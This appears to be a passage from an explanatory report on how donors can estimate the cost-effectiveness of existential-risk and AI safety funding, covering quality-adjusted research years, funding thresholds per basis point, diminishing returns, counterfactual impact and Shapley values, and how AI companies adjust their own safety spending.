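Analysts can instead count papers, career changes or laws and adjust the counts for quality. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, does this for programmes that recruit students. It measures research in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning and at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how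 models can withstand inputs meant to fool them.

The model converts everyone else's work into this unit:

QARYs per participant = researcher type × ability × sum over 60 years of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

For researcher type, a professor counts as 10 scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student counts as a tenth of a scientist. The benefit of a programme is the total with it minus the total without it.

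In the centre's simplest example, a $200,000 programme supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. Those who do would work for 58 years, on adversarial robustness with the programme and on something irrelevant to safety without it. Each student adds an expected 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the ten add 11.6, or 58 QARYs per million dollars.

The centre then applied the full model to four programmes: the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day course for high-school students; a summer course in machine learning safety for undergraduates; a student group at a leading university; and research stipends for undergraduates. The table shows QARYs per million dollars after each successive adjustment.

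| Adjustment | Atlas ($9 million) | Summer course ($330,000) | Student group ($350,000) | Stipends ($50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual costs and participant numbers | 15 | 190 | 520 | 560 |
| Career prospects and researcher type | 39 | 270 | 470 | 2,600 |
| Ability and relevance of research | 340 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 18,000 |
| Productivity, leaving AI and time discount | 4.7 | 19 | 140 | 340 |

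The last row is so much lower mainly because the centre values research 20% less for each year of delay. At that rate, about six years of research done eight years from now are worth one year done today. Atlas falls about seventyfold because its participants are the youngest, while the student group falls only about twentyfold because some of its members are already doctoral students. The student group ranks first if the discount rate is very high and ties for last if it is very low.

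Relevance matters even more. As a benchmark, the centre considered paying a talented scientist $500,000 to spend a year on trojans, hidden behaviours that someone has planted in a model. It assumed that the scientist had ten times the average ability and that trojans were ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness, which would make the year worth 100 QARYs. Adjusting for discounting and productivity reduces this to 84, or 170 per million dollars. A donor who thinks trojans are no more relevant than adversarial robustness would estimate 17 per million. The centre acknowledges that estimates of a programme's impact could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about relevance. Changes to costs and job prospects mostly moved the results by less than a factor of three.

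Most of the inputs were quick guesses that the centre collected second-hand and then adjusted. The key organisers of Atlas were too busy to contribute. One reader asked which inputs came from evidence such as participant surveys and which from the centre's own views. This matters to donors because a survey can correct a wrong guess about careers but can't settle a disagreement about which research is useful.

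### From outputs back to risk

People who accept the weights can use QARYs to rank recruitment programmes, but not to tell whether any of these programmes is better than buying respirators. For that, a donor needs to know how many QARYs it takes to lower existential risk by one basis point.

Reducing risk by one basis point takes roughly 260 years of work, using the middle of the ranges in Sempere's top-down estimate. If each of those years counts as one QARY, the stipends reduce risk by about 1,300 bp per billion dollars and the summer course by 73. If each counts as 100 QARYs, as the scientist's years do in the benchmark before discounting, the figures fall to 13 and 0.7. If respirators reduce risk by an illustrative 5 bp per billion dollars, the stipends are more cost-effective than respirators in both cases, but the summer course is more cost-effective only in the first.

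Research and policy work also need an exchange rate, because the model counts only technical research. Sempere points out that comparing different outputs requires either relative values again or a direct estimate of the risk reduction. Suppose $1 million can train eight researchers or ten policy workers. At the survey's rate of 0.7, the ten policy workers are worth seven researchers, so training researchers looks slightly better. But one commenter on the survey would trade more than ten of the typical policy workers it describes for one person who knows well how government works. If two of the ten turn out that well, the group is worth about 20 researchers.

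Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch take a similar approach to AI safety videos in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), partly because views are easier to measure than policy work or research. They estimate quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, multiplying minutes watched by scores for audience quality, how faithfully the video conveys its message, and how well that message fits the evaluators' aims.

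Even viewing time, which can be counted, can be wrong. One creator complained that the evaluation used a TikTok figure about ten times too low, and calculated 160 viewer-minutes per dollar instead of the evaluation's 18. Adjusting for quality is harder still. The makers of one channel thought an hour of viewing could be worth anywhere from 1/3 to 1/300 of an hour spent reading their website.

Mox, which announced a three-month fellowship for 20 video creators, cites a return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar and calls it an opportunity for "attention arbitrage". To match the respirators, the videos would have to lower existential risk by one basis point for every 24 billion minutes watched, or three minutes for each person on Earth. A donor can't judge from viewing figures alone whether that is likely.

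### Scoring rubrics

Most grant evaluators rely on expert intuition, according to Sempere, and some make it more systematic with a rubric, scoring each project on several criteria and adding up the points. Animal Charity Evaluators and Charity Entrepreneurship, two organisations that assess or start charities, have both used rubrics. Adding the points is a problem because the factors they represent usually multiply.

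Suppose an evaluator gives one, two or three points for addressing a risk of 10, 100 or 1,000 bp, and one, two or three points for removing 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of that risk. Two hypothetical programmes each cost $100 million.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk addressed | 100 bp (2 points) | 1,000 bp (3 points) |
| Share removed | 0.01% (1 point) | 1% (3 points) |
| Total score | 3 | 6 |
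| Risk reduction | 0.01 bp | 10 bp |
| Cost-effectiveness | 0.1 bp per billion dollars | 100 bp per billion dollars |

Programme B scores twice as high as Programme A but reduces risk a thousand times as much. An evaluator who divided a budget in proportion to the scores would give A a third of the money.

The scores still put the programmes in the right order, because each point stands for a factor of ten on both criteria. Suppose the evaluator also awards up to five points for good management, each representing only a 20% increase in effectiveness. If A earns five of these points and B earns one, A wins by eight points to seven, although B is about 480 times as cost-effective. The evaluator could fix this by making every point stand for a factor of ten. Management would then be worth less than half a point in total, but setting that weight requires estimating how much management changes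 effectiveness.

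## How cheap risk reduction must be to deserve funding

A funding bar is the lowest marginal cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still pay for something. Published bars for work on existential risk run from about $5 million to more than $100 billion per basis point. Sempere blames much of the confusion on people answering three different questions:

1. How much is averting a catastrophe worth to society?
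2. At what price does reducing existential risk do more good than the best global health charities?
3. How cheaply can a donor reduce existential risk through the best work available?

The choice between two ways of reducing existential risk should depend only on how much each costs for the same reduction. Sempere would pay $6,000 for good headphones if there were no alternative, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a donor might value a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk at $4 billion, but has no reason to pay that much if AI safety research can achieve it for an estimated $60 million.

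### What averting a catastrophe is worth

US government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. They infer this mainly from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point saves 33,000 of 330 million Americans in expectation, which is worth $330 billion to the United States by this standard. This figure excludes future generations and everyone in other countries.

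*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses this valuation in a model where spending on safety leaves people less to consume now but improves their chance of living out their lives. In the baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

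Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with starting risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was small or the spending achieved little. For comparison, Jones notes that Americans gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of US GDP is about $310 billion a year, nearly 200 times what donors give to AI safety nonprofits.

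However, the baseline result is inconsistent with the model's value of life. Spending 15.8% of an $85,000 income for ten years costs each American about $134,000. This lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million per life. The equations appear to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If the cost includes all ten years, the baseline case supports no spending, since the first $850 per person would lower the risk by about 0.35 basis points, worth roughly $350. The simulations use the same equations, so their spending levels are probably too high as well.

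Jones's broader point can still hold despite this problem, because the model assumes that money reduces risk very little. In the model, spending a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove 25 basis points (bp) of risk, or 0.0009 bp per billion dollars. The estimate of 17 bp per billion for AI safety research is almost 20,000 times higher. Even if that estimate is a thousand times too high, the next dollar of safety research is worth far more than a dollar to Americans. This supports spending more than today, but it doesn't show that the United States could usefully spend 1% of its GDP.

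#### The case for a government programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start from a list of measures the US government could fund, including protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, whether or not humanity recovers.

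The world has fewer than nine billion people, so such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. The programme would save at least 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume the government pays the whole cost at once, gets the benefit only after ten years and discounts it by 7% a year. The benefit is still worth $646 billion, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive.

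They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost.

A reduction of 0.1 percentage points is easier to believe than one of 0.5. Shulman and Thornley put the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, so the smaller reduction would remove roughly a twentieth of it and the larger more than a quarter. Over 90% of the money in their costing goes to biosecurity, but engineered pandemics contribute only about 0.3 points per decade to their total, so eliminating that risk would still fall short of 0.5 points. The true limit on what biosecurity could achieve is higher, because their total leaves out pandemics that would kill billions without ending civilisation. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* addresses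 the same question using the much lower forecasts from the 2022 tournament, and still finds a case for quite high spending as long as sufficiently cost-effective measures exist.

The programme reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points for $400 billion, or 0.025 basis points per billion dollars. Its effect on existential risk is even smaller, because humanity would survive some of the catastrophes it prevents. That would be a terrible use of a philanthropist's money, but it can still be good policy. A government that follows cost-benefit analysis should fund every measure whose benefits exceed its costs, and can raise taxes to do so, whereas a donor with a fixed sum has to find the measures that reduce risk the most per dollar.

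Mixing the two standards can also mislead governments. Shulman and Thornley warn advocates against counting an intervention's benefits to all future generations and then comparing its cost per life with a threshold agencies designed for present citizens. Almost any measure would pass, including ones that cost far more than voters would accept.

### The price that beats global health

The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. Reducing extinction risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points) would save, in expectation, 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. A donor who counts only those people and cares only about the expected number of lives saved should therefore prefer risk reduction whenever it costs less than $4 billion per basis point (equivalently, more than 0.25 basis points per billion dollars).

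Counting future people greatly raises the acceptable price of risk reduction. *Thresholds 1: what does good look like for longtermism*, by the charity analysts at SoGive, makes a similar calculation using £5,000 per life. The acceptable price per basis point is £4 billion when counting people alive today and £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ when counting the largest future population considered. The upper figure is more money than exists, so funders can't use it to set a budget.

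Other published answers are in the billions or tens of billions of dollars. When a researcher asked on a forum in 2021 how much donors should pay for a basis point, one reply gave $3.5 billion, based on the lives of people alive now, and Sempere's reply was more than $70 billion. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, said in an interview that her organisation had valued saving the world at $200 trillion, which is $20 billion per basis point or 0.05 bp per billion dollars. Sempere points out that this figure seems to be meant to test whether risk reduction beats global health, so Coefficient could accept it and still refuse to pay close to $20 billion for a basis point.

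#### Whether the far future counts

Grilo (2024) argues in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* that preventing extinction in the next few decades mostly makes slightly better futures more likely, such as one in which humanity lasts a little longer. It may add almost nothing to the chance of a future with astronomical numbers of people, and such futures account for nearly all of the expected value. If he is right, donors who value future generations can't assume that risk reduction is always the best use of their money.

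A commenter replied with the case of a healthy 22-year-old stranded on a desert island who can escape only by spending a dangerous week on a raft. Someone who survives that week can expect to live for decades, so making the journey safer adds far more than a few days of life. Whether humanity is in a similar position depends on whether the danger will pass, which Thorstad and believers in a time of perils disagree about. Donors who side with Grilo should use a bar that counts only benefits to people alive now or soon.

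Lewis (2018) made an early estimate of this kind in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*. He assumed that extinction would take 247 billion years of life from the people then alive, that the risk was 1% per century, and that $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth, which works out at 0.01 bp per billion dollars. The average cost was $9,200 per year of life, which is more cost-effective than much healthcare spending in rich countries but less so than the best health charities. This average overstates the cost, for the same reason given earlier for averages of dollars per basis point. Dividing a billion dollars by the model's expected benefit of 330,000 life-years gives about $3,000 per life-year.

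Both prices depend mainly on the assumed effectiveness. A commenter on Lewis's post assumed a 10% risk from AI and that a billion dollars of research would remove a hundredth of it, a reduction of 10 basis points per billion dollars. On those assumptions, saving a life costs $125, one-fortieth of the cost at the best health charities.

#### Malaria nets and attitudes to risk

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities compared twelve hypothetical $100 million projects to reduce existential risk with buying malaria nets. She counted only people living over the next 120 to 180 years. Each project could also have no effect or make the risk worse. The nets saved about 19 years of healthy life per $1,000. To do ten times as much good as the nets, a project needed to lower existential risk by about 1.5 bp per billion dollars. Dividing her results suggests that a project breaks even with the nets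 at around 0.17 bp per billion dollars.

This comparison is for a risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the average outcome. Duffy also scored the projects for donors with several kinds of risk aversion. Some dislike spending money that turns out to change nothing or to do harm. Others distrust uncertain probabilities and give extra weight to the worst plausible estimate of a project's effect. A third group gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, such as extinction. The table shows the approximate benefits per $1,000 of three of the projects, converted from the logarithms she published.

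| Project | Expected bp per billion dollars | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to uncertain probabilities (stronger version) | Averse to bad states of the world (moderate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable: 90% chance of an effect, which is good 90% of the time | 1.6 | 190 | 2 to 30 | 130 | 25 |
| Prone to backfire: 90% chance of an effect, good 55% of the time | 1.5 | 200 | −60 to −40 | 40 | 25 |
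| Long shot: 20% chance of an effect, good 55% of the time, but very large | 6.9 | 810 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Malaria nets | n/a | 19 | 16 to 20 | 16 | 20 |

A risk-neutral donor would value the reliable and backfire-prone projects almost equally. A donor even slightly averse to making no difference or doing harm would rank the reliable project near the nets and the backfire-prone one below doing nothing. Duffy writes that aversion to bad states of the world favours risk reduction over other causes, but in her table this aversion cuts the reliable project's lead over the nets from tenfold to almost nothing.

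Donors should be careful about lowering a project's score just because it will probably change nothing. A sprinkler system is worth installing even if the building never burns down. The chance that a project will backfire deserves more weight. Duffy assumes that every project does good on average, and that the harm from backfiring is no greater than the good from succeeding. Both assumptions might be false for a campaign that speeds up an arms race.

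Risk reduction competes for funding with animal welfare as well as global health. Under Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much animals can suffer, campaigns to free hens from cages do more good than every project in Duffy's model except three that she considers implausible. But they do less good than the reliable project above if the estimates for hens are much lower.

Rethink Priorities now compares causes without a single funding bar. Its 2026 model estimates what an additional dollar achieves in each of several charitable funds, over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, then combines the results across 14 worldviews. Five of these worldviews, which together have 30% of the weight, exclude effects more than 100 years away. Work on catastrophic risks scores far higher than other causes under worldviews that give meaningful weight to effects beyond 500 years, unless they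 are also so risk-averse that the chance of the work backfiring greatly lowers its score.

### What the best available work costs

A donor with a fixed sum to spend on reducing existential risk should fund the cheapest reductions first and continue until the money runs out. The funding bar is then the cost of the last basis point of risk reduction. Nobody has a list of what each reduction costs, so people have tried to infer the bar indirectly.

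Linch Zhang, who asked the 2021 forum question, would fund work that reliably lowered existential risk for $100 million per basis point (10 bp per billion dollars), or up to about $300 million per basis point if the opportunity was urgent. At $1 billion per basis point (1 bp per billion dollars), he leaned against full funding but would pay for research or a small start.

Zhang derived the lower price from an intervention that people had recently come to think worth funding, then adjusted for his own optimism and for how much money he expected donors to have. The result is roughly what informed people were willing to pay in 2021, but we can't tell from it whether that was too much. In September 2022 Zhang called the numbers off-the-cuff and worried about people basing large decisions on them. By then he thought the right price was more likely to be higher than lower.

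Sempere instead divides all the money available by all the risk. He estimates that donors concerned about existential risk have $3 billion to $15 billion and that the total risk is 7% to 30%, or 700 to 3,000 basis points. He reasons that it would be a good outcome if donors spent everything they had and eliminated the risk. Dividing one range by the other gives a mean of $5.4 million per basis point (185 basis points per billion dollars), with a range of $1.5 million to $13 million.

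Sempere calls this an ambitious threshold. Donors should eagerly fund anything cheaper, but they shouldn't reject everything more expensive. The threshold also depends on how much money donors have, and his capital figure is out of date. At the 2026 rate of more than $1.5 billion a year, donors would spend more than $3 billion in two years and more than $15 billion in ten. With the $100 billion of future capital in one 2026 forecast, the same division gives $33 million to $143 million per basis point, or 30 to 7 bp per billion dollars. A separate 2026 estimate of about 15 bp per billion for the next dollar spent lies within that range.

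#### An average price makes a poor bar

Even with the right amount of capital, dividing it by the total risk gives only the average price per basis point of removing all the risk. If donors fund the cheapest reductions first, the last basis point costs more than that average.

Suppose donors have $100 billion and face a risk of 10%, and each further $43 billion removes about 63% of whatever risk remains. Spending everything would lower the risk to 1%, at an average cost of $111 million per basis point. The first basis point would cost about $43 million and the last about $430 million. If donors refused to pay more than the average for any basis point, they would stop after spending $41 billion, with the risk still at 3.9% and $59 billion unspent.

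The numbers are illustrative, but whenever returns diminish, a donor who uses an average price as a bar will turn down work that the community can afford and should fund. Sempere's division leaves out how quickly returns diminish, which matters as much as how much money there is.

#### Comparing with a real alternative

Donors can avoid this problem by comparing a project with another they could fund. GiveWell does this by comparing global health charities with GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. For existential risk, Sempere suggests comparing projects with AI safety research, for which his model gives a median of 37 bp per billion dollars. A donor considering a less cost-effective project can fund that research instead.

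That works only while research programmes can use more money about as well as they used the last grant. If a new billionaire funded all the promising research, the threshold would have to change. Sempere also considered the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for existential-risk work, as a comparison. He rejected it because its returns diminish quickly, its results vary from year to year and its staff spend only about an hour on each grant.

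At the other end, Sempere estimates the highest price donors should pay. He imagines a worldwide effort that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 each per year, and lowers the risk from 100% to zero. Each basis point would cost about $3 billion, which is 0.33 bp per billion dollars. He concedes that a limit on what humanity could spend needn't apply to a small group of donors who value the future more. He still treats that price as a warning sign, because a solution that expensive could never grow large enough to remove the whole risk. This reasoning applies better to AI safety than to a small, well-understood risk that a limited programme could remove entirely.

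#### A bargain that comes from a slip

The lowest cost in Sempere's list of earlier figures appears to be about 80 times too low. The list gives $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point for a default project in Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, which reduces existential risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. If the 0.6% is an absolute reduction, it equals 60 basis points, so each basis point costs $133 million to $333 million, and the project achieves 3 to 7.5 basis points per billion dollars.

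It may achieve even less, because the 0.6% may be a relative reduction. Rethink Priorities measures effectiveness by the proportional reduction of yearly risk, according to its introduction to the model. Removing 0.6% of a 10% risk would lower that risk by only 6 basis points, at $1.3 billion to $3.3 billion per basis point.

Neither version should be used as a funding threshold. The project is an example with adjustable inputs, and it has a 97% chance of having no effect under the default settings. Rethink Priorities calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons. When the model includes a long future, the average result can be positive in one run and negative in the next, even with 150,000 simulated outcomes per run.

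### The bars in one unit

The table gives each figure in its source's own terms and then in the common unit. Most entries in the last two columns are conversions. Shulman and Thornley's basis points measure the risk of global catastrophe, so they are not fully comparable with the others.

| Question | Basis for the figure | Price per basis point | bp per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to society | American lives at $10 million each, the value Jones uses | $330 billion | 0.003 |
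| Worth to society | Shulman and Thornley, favourable inputs: $8 trillion for 0.5 points | $161 billion | 0.006 |
| Worth to society | Shulman and Thornley, cautious inputs: $646 billion for 0.1 points | $65 billion | 0.015 |
| Beats global health | Sempere's forum reply, 2021 | Upwards of $70 billion | Below 0.014 |
| Beats global health | Open Philanthropy: $200 trillion per world saved | $20 billion | 0.05 |
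| Beats global health | Duffy: as good as malaria nets | $6 billion | 0.17 |
| Beats global health | Present lives at $5,000 each | $4 billion | 0.25 |
| Beats global health | Another forum reply, 2021 | $3.5 billion | 0.29 |
| Beats global health | Duffy: ten times as good as malaria nets | $670 million | 1.5 |
| Best work available | Sempere's upper limit | $3 billion | 0.33 |
| Best work available | Zhang, 2021 | $100 million to $1 billion | 10 to 1 |
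| Best work available | All capital divided by all risk, with $100 billion | $33 million to $143 million | 30 to 7 |
| Best work available | Sempere's median for AI safety research | $27 million | 37 |
| Best work available | All capital divided by all risk, with $3 billion to $15 billion | $5.4 million | 185 |
| Illustration only | Rethink Priorities' default project, if the 0.6% is absolute | $133 million to $333 million | 7.5 to 3 |

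Grilo also collected funding bars from several people and found a median of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ of existential risk per dollar, or 2.2 bp per billion dollars. A median is informative only if everyone answered the same question, but lists of these figures often include Open Philanthropy's $20 billion and Zhang's $100 million as if they were comparable.

An individual donor can reach opposite decisions depending on whether they ask if a programme is worth its cost or if it is the best use of their money. Consider a hypothetical pandemic programme that costs $2 billion per basis point (bp) of existential risk reduced, or 0.5 bp per billion dollars. By the US government's value of life, the reduction is worth 165 times its cost, and the programme saves the lives of people alive today at half the cost of the best health charities. But a donor who could fund other work at 10 bp per billion would reduce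 existential risk twenty times as much with the same money, and should turn the programme down.

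## What an additional dollar changes

Most of the estimates so far are averages. The next dollar usually achieves less, partly because other people react to the money. For example, a donor might want to fund one more AI safety laboratory. If the field has cost $3 billion and removed 30 basis points (bp) of existential risk, as in the updated version of Sempere's top-down estimate, its average is 10 bp per billion dollars. The corrections below start from that figure, and their numbers are illustrative unless a source is given.

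### Diminishing returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt has argued that the benefits of research should often grow with the logarithm of spending:

risk reduction = a × ln(spending) + constant

The next dollar then reduces risk by a ÷ total spending. Each doubling of total spending reduces risk by the same amount, a × ln 2, and halves the effect of the next dollar.

To use the formula, the donor has to guess how much the field spent before it achieved anything. If the first $10 million achieved nothing and the rest removed 30 bp, then 30 = a × ln(3,000 ÷ 10), so a is about 5.3. The next dollar removes risk at a rate of 5.3 ÷ 3, or about 1.75 bp per billion dollars, which is less than a fifth of the average. Raising the guess from $1 million to $100 million only raises this rate from 1.2 to 2.9. Doubling the field's total spending to $6 billion, which would take about two years at the 2026 rate of giving,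 would remove another 3.6 bp.

The argument for the formula, in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, starts with one research problem that stays unsolved until total effort reaches some threshold. Nobody knows the threshold, even to within a factor of ten. A simple way to express this ignorance is to give every tenfold range the same probability between a lowest plausible cost x and a highest plausible cost y. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then

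ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)

If the cost of solving a problem could be anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion, each tenfold increase in spending adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds 7.5. Before any money is spent, the chance that success will come around the $3 billion mark is 3.6% per billion dollars. If $3 billion has been spent without success, that chance rises to 9.5% per billion, because the failure rules out the cheaper possibilities. Either way, the chance per dollar falls as spending grows, at least until spending nears the upper limit. If the problem may be impossible to solve, the chance per dollar must also be multiplied by the current probability that a solution exists.

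Cotton-Barratt's *Areas of endeavour* extends this to whole fields. Suppose that a field has many separate problems, that about as many cost $1 million to $10 million to solve as cost $10 million to $100 million, and that the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers solve the easier ones first, each tenfold increase in spending solves about as many problems as the last.

Cotton-Barratt checked the formula with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before. The formula predicts that returns halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort. When researchers worked on every problem in parallel, returns fell by a factor of only 1.4, because the field was running out of problems and effort was concentrating on the few that remained. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9. He doubts that this distortion matters much, since real fields tend to gain questions as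 they grow.

The formula also gives a way to test the example. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem with a 10% chance of being solved per doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable, at 1% per doubling, would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Most solvable problems should be at least that tractable. The example's 3.6 bp per doubling is only 0.36% of the 1,000 bp of AI risk that Ord estimates, well below 1%. At 1% per doubling, an additional dollar would reduce risk at a rate of 4.8 bp per billion dollars instead of 1.75. A donor who doubts that AI safety is so unusually hard should therefore start from a higher estimate.

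#### Where the logarithm fails

Some work has a large fixed cost. If a laboratory needs $100 million of computers before its first experiment, the first $99 million achieves nothing. Other work repeats a known task, such as packing respirators, so each dollar buys about as much as the last until the need is met. Cotton-Barratt also warns that the approximation can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of a field, and when one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

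*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) criticises charity evaluators who predict the return on the next dollar from the return on past ones. If a farmer needs two workers to lift a rock, the first adds nothing until the second arrives. A farmer who judged by the first worker's results would never hire the second. Campaigns for social change often work like this. Footbinding in China, for example, lasted a thousand years but ended within a generation once enough families had stopped.

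Suppose a campaign for an AI safety law will succeed once its total budget reaches some amount between $50 million and $100 million, with every amount equally likely. The campaign has $40 million. Another $10 million would have no chance of getting the law passed, but another $60 million would guarantee it. A donor who looks only at the next dollar would give nothing, so the donor has to judge the whole commitment. If the threshold were equally likely to be anywhere from $40 million to $100 million, another $10 million would have a one-in-six chance of getting the law passed. Looking only at the next dollar therefore misleads donors most when people know roughly where the threshold is.

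### Work that would have happened anyway

When a researcher takes a job that someone else would have done almost as well, the field gains the difference in output, plus whatever the other person does instead, minus the work the researcher gave up. Suppose the new hire produces 1 unit of safety research and the runner-up would have produced 0.8. The runner-up produces 0.5 elsewhere, and the hire would have produced 0.4 in their previous job. The net gain is 1 − 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.3 units.

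In 2026 an undergraduate choosing between AI safety and business built a calculator for the value of one more early-career safety researcher. It estimates that a student who graduates in 2029 would have about 3.6 working years before AI that matches human abilities makes the career pointless. After an adjustment for inexperience, those years are worth 1.7 years of average research, compared with about 15,000 for the whole field. In the calculator, each doubling of the field's research lowers the risk by 5%, and 30% of the student's contribution would not have happened otherwise. This is the calculator that misquoted Samotsvety's forecast, but that error doesn't affect the 30% assumption.

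With a cost of $100,000 a year and Samotsvety's actual estimate of 25% for the AI risk, these inputs give about 17 bp per billion dollars. Halving the 30% would halve the result. The student describes the 30% as a judgement call, found no measurements of it, and isn't sure anyone could measure it.

The only evidence offered is that applications to MATS grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows 1.25-fold. The student takes this as a sign that not everyone is replaceable, but it could equally show the opposite. At those rates, the number of applicants per working researcher triples in three years. If many of the applicants are good, the field is short of places, and a person who takes one mostly displaces someone else. If few are good, the field is short of talent, and a strong candidate is hard to replace. When places are short, a donor can help more than an applicant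 can, because money can create places.

Applying the 30% to the laboratory lowers its marginal figure from 1.75 to 0.53 bp per billion dollars. The figure would be 0.18 at 10% and 1.4 at 80%. If another funder would have paid for the laboratory, the donor has in effect paid for whatever that funder supports instead.

### Sharing the credit

Counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total impact, as the three claims to the safety bill did. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) illustrates the problem with an example of two donors. With the figures rescaled to the units used here, each donor has $10 million. They can jointly fund a $20 million project that lowers risk by 0.15 bp, or each can fund a separate project that lowers risk by 0.10 bp.

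In the joint project, the first donor to join adds nothing and the second adds 0.15 bp. Each donor's Shapley value is the average over both orders, 0.075 bp. In the separate projects, each donor adds 0.10 bp regardless of order.

| | Joint project | Separate projects |
|---|---|---|
| Each donor's counterfactual impact | 0.15 bp | 0.10 bp |
| Sum of the two | 0.30 bp | 0.20 bp |
| Each donor's Shapley value | 0.075 bp | 0.10 bp |
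| Actual risk reduction | 0.15 bp | 0.20 bp |

If each donor looks for the highest counterfactual impact, both choose the joint project, and risk falls by less than if each had looked for the highest Shapley value, which would have led them to choose separate projects.

The sum can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither had any counterfactual impact, but each has a Shapley value of one half. Hiring is similar. If seven equally good people apply for a job worth 100 units and would otherwise be idle, none of them has any counterfactual impact. The Shapley value gives the organisation that created the job 87.5 units and each applicant about 1.8. (Sempere's figures of 85.7 and 2.4 fit six applicants, not seven.)

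These shares are useful for dividing credit after the fact, but a donor who uses them to choose between projects can pick the worse one. A reader of Sempere's post gave an example in which the other donor has already paid for half of the joint project and can't take the money back. Finishing it would lower risk by 0.15 bp, while funding a separate project would lower it by 0.10 bp. A donor who counted only half the joint project's benefit, or 0.075 bp, would choose the separate project and reduce risk by less. Another reader replied that the correct calculation treats the first payment as fixed and credits the second donor with the full 0.15 bp. That is right, but the second donor's Shapley value then equals their counterfactual impact.

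Another commenter gave a clearer example. One programme saves three lives for $5,000, but another donor is 99.9% certain to fund it. A second programme saves one life and has no other donor. If the two donors split the credit, funding the first programme counts as saving 1.5 lives, so it looks better than the second, even though it would almost certainly save no additional lives.

Defenders of the Shapley value answer that other donors' plans are rarely fixed. Large funders meet the same partners every year, and those partners adjust their giving to what they expect the funders to do. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* argues for sharing credit when donors cooperate this way. But a donor who expects others to adjust can include that in the counterfactual. In Sempere's example, each donor mistakenly treats the other's choice as settled when talking could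 change it.

The shares also depend on how one counts participants. Sempere describes a charity that spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders, which persuade 500,000 more people to use a government programme. If the government counts as one participant, the charity gets credit for 250,000 people, at $0.40 each. Counting the government as ten agencies, all necessary, reduces that to about 45,000 people, at $2.20 each. The donor considering the laboratory shouldn't divide the 0.53 bp by the number of participants, because the replacement factor already accounts for what would happen without the gift.

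### How AI companies react

AI companies have their own reasons to make AI safer. *Why AI safety should be for-profit* lists lawsuits, fines, nervous investors and the need to keep staff. According to an argument published in September 2026, a company funds safety work until another dollar spent on it earns as much as another dollar spent on making its AI more capable. If donors supply some of the safety work, the company reaches that point after spending less of its own money.

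Suppose a company would stop funding safety work once the total reached $500 million. If donors provide $100 million of research that is as useful to the company as its own, the company will spend only $400 million and the total won't change. In effect, donors have given the company $100 million, which it will probably use to build more capable AI faster.

The full effect occurs only if the outside research is a perfect substitute for the company's own, and the company knows about it, chooses its spending purely for profit, and still pays for some of this kind of research itself. These conditions come closest to holding for work such as training current models not to take harmful actions. In a discussion on *ceselder's Shortform*, one participant pointed out that customers already want AI that follows instructions and doesn't leak personal data. Another partly agreed but doubted that interpretability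 or preventing scheming (an AI hiding its real aims) would make products more profitable. *When is AI safety research harmful* likewise suggests that highly theoretical research is less likely than empirical work to happen anyway.

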